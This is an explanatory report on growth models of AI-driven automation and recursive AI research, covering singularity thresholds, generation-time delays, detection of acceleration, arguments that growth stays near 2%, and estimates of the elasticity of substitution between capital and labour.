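GATE, a model that the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025, ties automation to computing power. Investors buy chips, and research makes both the chips and the algorithms more efficient. The economy uses some of this computing power to train AI systems and the rest to run them as workers. Larger training runs allow AI to do a larger fraction of tasks. The extra output can then pay for more chips and research.

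The user of the model chooses how much training is enough to automate every task, and this choice can make automation finish much sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario. In a simplified example, each tenfold increase in training automates another tenth of all tasks, and training grows exponentially. Machines then take over the same number of tasks each year, rather than the same percentage of those that remain, so they take over the last task on a definite date. At σ = 0.5, effective labour grows at about 20% a year ten years before that date and 40% a year five years before it. Output can keep up with effective labour only if investment in machines does too.

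In such a model, the computing power needed for full automation matters more than anything in the national accounts, but nobody has measured it. Extrapolating from the growth of computing power can give a faster path to full automation than extrapolating from past automation. Data could also contradict the faster forecast more easily, because full automation within ten years would soon require growth well above 2%.

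Falling computing costs may not affect all firms equally either. *AI and Scale* (2026), a task model published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, separates the fixed cost of training an AI system from the cost of each use. Large firms automate first because they can spread the fixed cost over more work. For computer vision, the model projects that automation will reach 23% of firms by 2035, and that these firms will account for 60% of employment. Labour's share of income falls and then recovers as σ between workers and AI drops from above 1 to below 1. Farboodi and colleagues expect σ to move in the opposite direction in the long run, as machines become perfect substitutes for people.

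## AI that does research

In the task models, research is one more kind of work that machines take over, but it also determines how fast machines improve. If machines do the research, better machines lead to still better machines, as I. J. Good argued in 1965. Growth then depends on how quickly better machines increase the supply of research, compared with how quickly the research needed for each new advance rises.

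### Research by people

Charles Jones put the race into an equation in 1995:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the level of technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures what extra effort adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many advances a year, and if they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

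growth of A = c·E^λ / A^β

Suppose β is 1 and the number of researchers stops rising. Technology then improves by the same absolute amount every year, so growth that starts at 2% a year falls to 1% after 50 years and keeps falling. Growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β)·(growth of E) = r·(growth of E)

With r at 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year produces technology growth of 2% a year. If technology temporarily grows faster than that, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the workforce does, and growth falls back toward 2%.

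The equation implies a limit on long-run growth, because the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this is why long-term growth has never gone much above 3% a year. In their example, where λ and β are both 0.2 and capital's share is 30%, they calculate that output grows about 1.5 times as fast as population. Their equations imply a factor of 2.4, since output must grow as fast as capital on a steady path. In either case, growth depends on the birth rate. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income per person.

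### Software that improves software

AI could break the link with population. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software, measured by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. If the number of chips is constant, research effort E is proportional to A. The equation becomes

growth of A = g₀·(A/A₀)^(λ−β)

where g₀ and A₀ are the growth rate and the efficiency at the start. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find by a factor of 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is above 1. This is the equation dx/dt = x^(1+ε) from the start of the report, with ε equal to λ − β.

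Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives the time needed to reach any level of A:

t = [1 − (A₀/A)^(λ−β)] / [(λ − β)·g₀]

As A goes to infinity, the top of the fraction goes to 1, so the date of the singularity is

T = 1 / [(λ − β)·g₀]

Li and colleagues illustrate this with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, taken from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others. If efficiency initially grows by 15.4% a month, a rate that would double it in four and a half months, T is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

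The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether growth accelerates, but the date of the singularity depends on the difference between them. Halving both parameters leaves r at 1.39 but delays the singularity from 17 months to 33. The illustrative λ is also unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas, whereas Jones assumed that λ was at most 1.

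An r slightly below 1 can still have large effects. With a constant number of chips, growth fades, but if computing power C keeps growing, software settles at

growth of A = [r/(1 − r)]·(growth of C)

Software improves as fast as computing power expands if r is 0.5, and nine times as fast if r is 0.9. If r is exactly 1, growing computing power produces acceleration without bound but no singularity, as in Nordhaus's model. Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal for the distant future but much less for the first few years.

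*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) traces this kind of model back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described a hardware version in 1985. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speeds become infinite four years from the start. Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which means β is zero. In reality, the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

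In the software model, the number of AI researchers becomes infinite, but each is no more intelligent than at the start. Ord therefore calls it a "labour explosion" and considers it a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent. The model does not describe the economy, where unlimited software need not produce unlimited output if other tasks hold output back, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculations.

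### Machines that also produce the goods

The economy offers a second way to expand research, which is to build more machines. Suppose machines do all the work in both production and research, and only land and similar inputs are fixed. Let γ (gamma) be the share of income that goes to these fixed inputs. With the amount of land set to 1, output is

Y = A·K^(1−γ)

so that

growth of Y = growth of A + (1 − γ)·(growth of K)

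If investment keeps the stock of machines growing as fast as output, this simplifies to

growth of Y = (growth of A)/γ

A 1% improvement in technology therefore raises output by 1/γ%, because the extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output. At a γ of 0.1, the total gain is 10%. Now suppose the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on research. Research effort is then proportional to Y, and Y is proportional to A^(1/γ). Putting this into the research equation gives

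growth of A = constant × A^(λ/γ − β)

The exponent is positive if λ/γ is greater than β, so growth accelerates if

r > γ

This condition also appeared in earlier sections, for Kremer's farmers and for machine workers. Erdil and Besiroglu prove a different form of it, in which r plus the returns to scale on everything the economy can build must exceed 1.

Because γ is a share of income, it can't be more than 1, so this condition is never stricter than the one for software. The software condition is the special case in which γ equals 1, because only technology can grow when the stock of chips is constant. Improvements in software then have to overcome diminishing returns without the investment that adds to growth in the whole economy. With Erdil and Besiroglu's r of 0.32, progress in software that improved only itself would slow down, while an economy run by machines could still accelerate.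 The comparison is only illustrative, because r for AI software and r for the whole economy describe different kinds of research and may differ.

A weaker condition doesn't mean faster acceleration. The derivation assumed that the stock of machines keeps pace with output, but when growth is speeding up, construction falls behind. Allowing for this leaves the threshold unchanged but lowers the exponent on output from β(r − γ) to

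ε = β(r − γ) / [1 + β(1 − γ)]

With λ at 1, β at 3 and land's share at 10%, ε falls from 0.7 to 0.19. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 14% instead of 62%. Without depreciation, an economy on this path grows at 10% a year 53 years before the singularity and 30% a year 18 years before it. An economy could therefore pass the threshold and then have decades of fast but not yet extraordinary growth.

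The condition also depends on strong assumptions. It treats γ as constant, which means the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, land's share of income rises towards 100% as machines multiply. Output eventually becomes proportional to A alone, and growth accelerates only if r is above 1, as in the software model. The same happens if people remain essential to some tasks and machines are poor substitutes for them.

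Technology also has to raise the productivity of all inputs together, so that better ideas can make up for a shortage of machines and vice versa. Erdil and Besiroglu analyze a worst case in which ideas and machines are useful only in fixed proportions. If doubling both would quadruple output in that case, growth is sure to accelerate only when r is above one half, and they estimate r at 0.32.

The way businesses organise research could also weaken the loop. Davidson discusses a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which research has increasing returns, but new firms spread research spending more thinly, entering the market at exactly the rate that keeps growth steady. If this mechanism carried over to machine researchers, adding them might not accelerate growth. Davidson finds some of the model's implications implausible, including that the number of firms grows faster than the population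 and that banning new firms would send output to infinity in finite time. He still takes the model as a sign that market forces might keep growth steady in a way economists do not yet understand.

### The time around the loop

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous, as if a better AI system started improving its successor the moment it existed. Real systems improve in steps, because engineers or AI agents have to design, train and deploy each new model before it can contribute. Ord argues that these steps make a finite-time singularity much harder to reach than the standard equations suggest.

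His argument can start from the equation dA/dt = A². If A starts at 1 and time is measured in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, and each generation adds A² to the current value of A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. A grows very fast but is finite in every year, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. The same is true whatever finite amount each generation adds.

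A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord defines the generation time as the time one trip around the loop takes. He proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit as the number of generations increases. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. A would reach infinity even if each generation improved it by the same small amount.

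For a singularity to arrive, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, so the singularity never arrives, however much each generation adds. By year ten there have been more than 12,000 generations, and each new one takes about 40 minutes. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite and the singularity comes after about 100 years.

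Generation times are easy to confuse with doubling times. If every generation takes a year but has a larger growth factor than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the fixed generation time rules out a singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A loop that runs through chip manufacturing can take decades, and training a new model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the loop, then settle at a fast exponential rate once the loop can't get shorter. Eventually it would level off as AI approached a limit on its abilities. This path is his best guess and does not follow from the theorem, because it also assumes that each generation improves A by a constant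 percentage.

The usual equations, where the growth of A depends on a power of A, have no path on which growth accelerates without bound but never reaches a singularity. Ord shows that other formulas do, such as dA/dt = A·log A, a close relative of the example from Sandberg's overview. This formula could apply if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each one became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Multiplying by log(log A) as well makes growth faster still, and further nested logarithms can be added indefinitely without producing a singularity. If feedback is instantaneous, these formulas cover a narrow range of cases, and small changes in the returns to research would push an economy out of that range. With a minimum generation time, however, all faster-than-exponential growth follows such paths.

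Li and colleagues reach a similar result from a continuous equation in which improved software contributes to research only after a fixed delay. Any delay removes the singularity, but if r is above 1, growth still accelerates without limit. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r over each delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold improvement becomes a ten-thousandfold one.

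A delay also matters while efficiency is still far from infinite. With the same parameters and a three-month delay, the solution to their equation has software only about ten times as efficient as at the start when the version without a delay reaches infinite efficiency. After two years, it is about 50 times as efficient as at the start. This is rapid progress, but much slower than the formula for T suggests.

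A delay prevents a singularity only if it has a minimum length. Erdil and Besiroglu include investment delays in their model of machine workers, but they spread these out over time, so some of each dollar invested becomes productive almost immediately. If output grew more than in proportion to capital, their equation would still produce a singularity, even with an average delay of several years. Ord's argument therefore depends on whether any part of the feedback can avoid the slow steps. Li and colleagues say that their result does not cover systems with an additional, instantaneous channel.

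The distinction between unbounded acceleration and a singularity is less important for the economy than it sounds, because the equations stop applying before output becomes infinite. Ord warns that AI could make research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve, by packing ten years of progress into each year. His argument is a better reason to distrust a calculated date for a singularity than to dismiss acceleration.

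### Chance and late warnings

A formula that gives a single date also leaves out luck. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea improves software by a given percentage, and better software makes the next one likely to arrive sooner. They find that the threshold stays the same, with a singularity certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But its date becomes a probability distribution, whose width depends on how much each idea improves software.

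They also ask when an observer could tell that progress is accelerating. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the observer sees every idea, knows the initial rate at which ideas arrive, and knows how quickly that rate would rise if progress were accelerating. After a preset number of ideas, the observer decides between acceleration and steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table uses their illustrative parameters and leaves out any delay.

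| Improvement from each idea | Average date of singularity | 5–95% range | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average date of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
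| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small ideas, the date of the singularity is fairly predictable. At detection, most of the time before it still remains, and software is less than four times as efficient as at the start. If each idea doubles efficiency, detection takes nine ideas, by which point software is 512 times as efficient and progress is about 11 times as fast. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because nothing in the data directly corresponds to the size of an idea.

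In the model, uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to the remaining time, so waiting does not make the forecast relatively more precise. If each idea doubles efficiency, a response that takes a year to prepare has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response started then would have less than a 95% chance.

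A real observer would have a harder job, because it is often unclear what counts as an idea or whether it works. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, and withdrew three of them a day later after someone found a sign error. Li and colleagues think detection might take about 1.6 times as many ideas if the observer also had to estimate the initial rate, though they have not proved this.

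Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible singularity dates much more than chance does. Li and colleagues turn one published range for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If r does exceed 1, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because an r barely above 1 puts the singularity extremely far away. These numbers depend on the chosen distribution, so they are not a forecast.

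If people permanently move half of the AI systems doing research to other work, such as safety, the singularity in the example still happens, but after about 44 months instead of 17. To prevent it, they would have to keep raising the diverted share, to 47% when software is ten times as efficient and 85% when it is a thousand times as efficient.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a more direct test that measures how the speed of improvement changes with the level of capability. If a 1% gain in capability consistently raises the speed by more than 1%, a singularity is possible. Limits on power, cooling or data transfer can rule it out by capping how fast systems improve. Ord agrees that such measurements are evidence, but argues that they can't establish whether a singularity will happen, because that depends on returns at every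 future level of capability and the data cover only a small range. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would be finite at every date, even though the first three months would look explosive.

A measure can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks, even if it is still hopeless at others. He has the same concern about METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Economic models need a measure of how much research AI systems do, and a score on a fixed set of tasks is not a reliable substitute.

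### What Nordhaus held fixed

Nordhaus assumes that machines improve at a constant rate, h, whereas in models of AI research h depends on who does the research. In Nordhaus's simulation, the workforce is constant, yet machines improve by 10% a year for 80 years. If a constant number of people did the research and ideas got harder to find, h would fall towards zero. Even if the research workforce grew by 1% a year, keeping h at 10% would require an r of 10.

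Once growth takes off, however, a constant h looks too conservative. By year 80, output is growing by more than 200% a year. If the economy spent a constant fraction of output on research, research effort would grow at the same rate, and machines would improve much faster than before. His assumption implies that research gets harder just quickly enough to cancel the entire increase in effort, however large.

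Nordhaus objects that idea-based models require inventive effort to avoid diminishing returns. This is true when the number of researchers is constant, since growth then continues only if β is zero, but not when machines do the research and the economy can build more of them. In Nordhaus's economy, σ is above 1, so the share of income going to labour and other fixed inputs falls towards zero. The threshold γ falls with it, so any positive r eventually exceeds γ. If output paid for research and feedback were instantaneous, his unbounded acceleration would become a finite-time singularity, even if ideas got harder to find very quickly.

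Nordhaus's economic indicators might also miss the early stages of such a process if software research accelerated inside a few companies while people still did most other work.

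## The case that growth stays near its historical rate

People who expect growth to stay near 2% a year start with the United States, where income per person has grown at about that rate for 150 years, making the average American nearly twenty times as rich. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived during that time, and none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that many of these inventions also automated part of research, for example through better scientific instruments.

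The U.S. growth rate has varied, but with no clear upward trend. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) reports growth of 1.75% a year between 1870 and 1929, 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s, and 1.74% from 1970 to 1994. Incomes double in 32 years at the highest of these rates and in 40 years at the lowest.

In a talk on the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025) page, Jones suggests that growth would have slowed without these inventions, because ideas get harder to find. Each big invention made up for the fading gains from the last, and AI might keep growth at 2% for another 50 years. In slides from February 2026, Jones labels this scenario "business as usual" and calls it pessimistic but possible, though he doesn't expect it. In the abstract of his 2026 essay, which appears in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026),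 he calls faster growth "distinctly possible".

The record therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, but it shows that a technology can transform daily life without speeding up growth, so impressive AI systems are weak evidence that growth will accelerate.

### Why rising inputs did not speed up growth

Steady growth is hard to reconcile with models in which growth depends on how much an economy invests or how many researchers it employs, because both have risen. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) uses this to test such models. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5% too high. So either nothing since 1880 had a large and lasting effect on growth, or several such effects happened to cancel out. A variable that permanently raises growth in a model therefore shouldn't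 have a large trend in the data.

In one family of models, output is proportional to a broad stock of capital, Y = A·K. Growth is then A·i − δ, where i is the share of output invested and δ is the depreciation rate. If capital is worth three years of output, A is one third, and raising i by one percentage point adds a third of a point to growth permanently. After 30 years, output would be about 10% higher than without the increase, and the gap would still be widening. In data from advanced economies since 1950, Jones finds that the same increase eventually raises output per person by only about 1.1%, and that growth returns to normal within ten years.

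Another family of models assumes that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, so under these models productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. It did not rise, and in France and Japan it fell while the research workforce grew. Some other trend could have offset the extra researchers only if it had strengthened exponentially at just the right pace.

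The test is less precise than the 5% figure suggests. Average growth was 0.1 percentage points higher after 1950 than before 1929, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +1.9 points. Growth varies so much from year to year that the underlying rate could have doubled without contradicting the data. Growth has also been less steady in some other countries than in the United States. In Japan, it averaged 4 points higher after 1950 than before 1929, and in Germany 2.2 points higher, though it later declined in both. Jones attributes such jumps mainly to rebuilding after World War II.

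Jones notes in a footnote that if A in the equation Y = A·K also grows, the growth rate rises exponentially, which contradicts the historical record. The economy in Nordhaus's model approaches this equation once capital earns nearly all income. The contradiction implies that the United States had not reached that state, but it could still reach it later.

In a companion article, Jones (1995) corrected the research models with the equation from the previous section, in which ideas get harder to find. Jones's evidence rules out models in which growth rises with every increase in investment or research. It does not rule out acceleration from AI, because growth in the corrected model can still accelerate once machines do the research.

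### Baumol's cost disease and consumer demand

A string quartet needs four players, just as it did in 1800, but their wages have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has soared. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. It can slow the whole economy, because the growth of total consumption is an average across industries, weighted by what people spend on each. (Weak links have the same effect inside production.)

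Suppose people split their spending evenly between two industries, one with productivity growth of 4% a year and one with none. Total consumption grows by 2% a year at first. Later growth depends on the elasticity of substitution in demand, meaning how readily consumers switch to whatever gets cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, the fast industry's share of spending falls to 27% after 50 years, and growth falls to 1.1%. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards the fast industry and growth rises, which Nordhaus calls "Baumol's cost euphoria".

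He looked for signs of either in American consumer spending, using data on 89 sectors that start in 1929 for about half of them. His regression is

change in log share of spending = constant + b × change in log relative price

If b is positive, goods that become relatively expensive take up more of people's budgets, so growth slows. In the simplest case, the elasticity of substitution is 1 − b.

| Period | b | t-statistic | Implied elasticity |
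|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 1.17 |
| The four periods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.81 |
| 1929–2012 as one period | 0.44 | 2.04 | 0.56 |

A t-statistic above about 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. (Nordhaus gives a p-value of 0.012 for the first period, but this must be a mistake, because a t-statistic of 1.10 implies about 0.28.) Nordhaus concludes that demand is inelastic, so changes in spending hold growth back.

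That reading is fair for the whole period but doubtful for recent decades. Of the four periods, only 1948–1969 gives a clear result. From 1969 to 2012 the coefficient is −0.02, and after 1990 it leans towards euphoria. The regression also assumes that rising incomes don't shift spending towards sectors whose prices are rising. If people spend more on health care because they are richer while its price is also rising, demand will look less elastic than it is.

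The evidence from information technology is no clearer. Between 1990 and 2012, consumers spent a growing share of their budgets on information equipment and internet access as prices fell, but a shrinking share on video and photographic equipment. A smaller share of income also goes to computers than in the late 1990s, and in the San Francisco Fed talk Jones suggests that the same could happen to AI. The price of using language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to an abstract that Taylor reprints, so buyers would have to use about a thousand times as much to spend the same amount.

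Nordhaus estimates that shifts in spending have lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. A drag that small could hardly prevent an acceleration that had another cause.

Favourable demand couldn't produce a singularity either. In an example close to one of Nordhaus's, productivity rises by 11% a year in information goods and 1% in everything else, information goods start with 2% of spending, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth starts at 1.2% a year and reaches 6% only after about 155 years, when information goods account for half of spending. It can never exceed the 11% rate for information goods, because buying more of them doesn't make the economy better at producing them. In Nordhaus's supply-side model, by contrast, firms reinvest information capital to produce more of it.

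### New work for people

Automation might never take over all human tasks, because people keep inventing new ones, such as writing software. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a growth model on this idea in 2016. In their model, automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, while innovation replaces old tasks with more complex ones that people do better. If machines take over 2% of all tasks each year and new tasks for people add another 2%, people keep doing the same share of the work. Growth and capital's share of income can then stay constant even though automation continues.

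In the model, automation and the creation of new tasks for workers tend to stay in balance. When machines take over tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to capital, which makes further automation less profitable and creating new tasks more profitable. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms end up automating everything.

There is some evidence both that automation is replacing existing tasks and that new ones are appearing. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, report that demand for skills such as writing and translation has fallen by 20–50% on online labour markets, while demand for AI-specific work has grown. They found no academic study that systematically tries to predict new occupations, so it is hard to predict how many there will be. Over a longer period, automation seems to have outpaced the creation of new tasks. Jones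 and Tonetti's ChatGPT estimates show machines doing a growing share of tasks since 1950, though a fixed list of tasks could miss new ones.

Nordhaus expects superintelligent machines to win this race, but even he thinks people would keep one occupation, working out how to protect themselves from the machines. New tasks keep growth steady only while people are better at them than machines. If machines could learn a new task as quickly as a person, they would take it over almost as soon as it appeared. The argument is therefore a reason to expect acceleration to be delayed, but it rules acceleration out only if people always keep an advantage in some new work.

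### Acemoglu's ten-year forecast

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. From experiments, he estimated savings of 27% on labour costs, or about 14.4% of the total cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. He lowered the forecast to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn.

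Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded to Acemoglu in 2024 by putting other published estimates into his formula. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks AI will affect. The assumed savings are less controversial, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find productivity gains of 15–30% in field experiments and 20–60% in controlled trials. They also find that over 70% of the experiments cover simple tasks, which supports Acemoglu's caution about harder ones.

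The formula gives modest results even with generous inputs. If firms used AI for every exposed task, TFP would rise by 2.9% over the decade. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 25%, or about 2.3% a year. That would roughly double growth in income per person for ten years, but the growth would not be explosive.

But the formula can only give a one-time gain, because it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. Acemoglu did not expect AI to transform science within ten years. His inputs also come from studies of early language models, and AI can now do many more tasks. The forecast is a reason to think large gains will take more than a decade, but it has little bearing on whether growth accelerates after that.

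### Energy, materials and time to build

Production needs energy, water, minerals and land, and better software doesn't create more of them. If output grew by 30% a year for a decade, it would rise nearly fourteenfold. Even if the energy needed for each unit of output fell by 2% a year, the economy would end the decade using eleven times as much energy.

Nordhaus replies that technology can reduce the need for resources, perhaps as fast as output grows. His example is computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, or 55 watts for each calculation per second. A desktop computer in 2016 performed ten trillion calculations a second on 75 watts. By these figures, the energy per calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion (Nordhaus rounds it to ten trillion), or halved about every 20 months for 70 years.

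The example shows how far efficiency can improve when the product is information. It is weaker evidence for steel, food or transport, where the product has mass and people want it in a particular place. An economy that produced mostly information could escape many of these limits, but people would still need food and housing.

A limit on the level of output doesn't prevent growth from accelerating before the economy reaches it. If resources allowed an economy a hundred times the size of today's, it could grow by 30% a year for more than 17 years before reaching the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who cite physical limits rarely estimate how much growth those limits would permit. Without such estimates, physical limits rule out infinite output but not several decades of very fast growth.

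Construction and reorganisation also take time. Factories had to change their layout to make good use of electric motors. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the end of that transition to the 1940s, about 60 years after Edison's first experiments. AI may spread faster, because firms can install software without rebuilding a factory, but robots, power stations and chip plants take years to build.

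Delays of this kind slow growth but don't bring it back to 2%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of cheap machine workers, growth before depreciation would still be 14% a year if the wait between saving and production averaged ten years, and 9% if it averaged thirty.

Governments could hold growth down for longer by restricting the development and use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the more serious objections to explosive growth, but they doubt that enough countries would keep up the restrictions as AI became cheaper and more profitable. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%.

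## How easily capital replaces labour: the estimates

The models assume different values for the elasticity of substitution, σ, partly because they apply it to different pairs of inputs. Nordhaus's model requires σ above 1 between information capital and everything else. In models with machine workers, AI has to be a near-perfect substitute for people, while other capital can be a much poorer one. In task models, σ is below 1 between tasks, but machines replace people freely within a task once firms can automate it. AI research depends on another elasticity, between computing power and researchers. Economists have mostly estimated σ between all capital and all labour, which tests Nordhaus's model fairly directly and the others only indirectly.

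In Nordhaus's model, a σ above 1 is enough only because machines keep improving. Investment alone can sustain growth only if σ is higher still, and in some economies no value is high enough. Suppose people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, the capital stock is worth three years of output, and capital's share of income is 35%. An extra dollar of capital then adds about 12 cents a year to output. Even if capital replaced labour perfectly, so that this return never fell, saving 20% of output would eventually replace less than half of the capital that wears out.

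### Why the same data fit different values

The basic way to estimate σ is to compare changes in capital per worker with changes in the wage relative to the cost of using capital. But new technology may also have changed how much capital firms want. Allowing for this gives

growth of K/L = σ·(growth of W/R) + (σ − 1)·(growth of A/B)

where W is the wage, R is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, and A and B are the productivity of capital and of labour. Economists can observe K/L and W/R but not A/B, which leaves one equation with two unknowns.

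Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden showed in 1965 that smooth data over time can't separate how easily capital replaces labour from the effects of changing technology. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone, when either demand or supply may have shifted. Researchers therefore need something that changes relative prices without also changing the technology.

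The economist Alwyn Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that between 1987 and 2021 capital per unit of labour in the American private sector grew by 1.7% a year, and the wage relative to the cost of capital by 0.9%. TFP grew by 0.58% a year and labour's share averaged 59%. The table applies the equation to these figures.

| Assumed σ | Implied yearly change in capital's productivity | Implied yearly change in labour's productivity |
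|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | −1.8% | 2.3% |
| 1.25 | 1.9% | −0.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Every row fits the averages equally well, so choosing between them takes an assumption about technology.

Nordhaus had the same problem with data on American non-farm businesses. He estimated σ once assuming that progress helps capital and labour equally, and once with a steady trend in favour of one of them.

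| Period | σ without a trend | σ with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Nordhaus concludes that σ is close to 1, but every value in the second column, the one that matches his model, is below 1. That column matches because all progress in his model improves capital at a constant rate, which produces a steady trend in A/B.

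### Estimates below 1

Most studies that use data over time include such a trend, and Grossman and Oberfield report that these studies typically find σ below 1. Andrew Young (2012), in *U.S. Elasticities of Substitution and Factor Augmentation at the Industry Level*, estimated σ for 35 American industries between 1960 and 2005. σ was probably below 1 in a large majority of the industries and below 0.62 for the economy as a whole. Young also found that technological progress mostly augmented labour.

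Including a trend solves the identification problem only if relative productivity followed that trend. The trend can also absorb slow adjustment, such as a factory taking years to replace its machinery after wages rise. The estimate then reflects only what firms do quickly, and the true long-run σ could be higher.

Chirinko and Mallick (2014), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, tested this with data on American industries. They used a statistical filter to remove fluctuations lasting less than eight years, then compared the growth of each industry's capital-output ratio with the growth of its relative price of capital. Their preferred estimate of σ is 0.40. When they included the shorter fluctuations, the estimate fell by 40–70%. So the concern about slow adjustment is justified, but correcting for it still leaves σ far below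 1.

Data on individual factories offer a better solution to the identification problem, because wages differ between places for reasons unrelated to a factory's technology. Devesh Raval used wage differences that arise from how pleasant places are to live in and from the local effects of national changes in other industries. According to Grossman and Oberfield, he found a long-run σ of 0.3 to 0.5 within factories.

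σ can be higher for a whole sector than for a single plant. When wages rise, each plant uses more machines, and plants that already rely on machines also gain customers because their costs rise less. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) shows how to combine the two effects. In the simplest case, σ for the sector is a weighted average of σ within plants and the elasticity of demand for a plant's product. For example, if these are 0.4 and 4, and demand has a weight of 5%, σ for the sector is 0.58. The weight on demand depends on how much plants differ in their use of capital. In American manufacturing they don't differ much, and most of the resulting estimates lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

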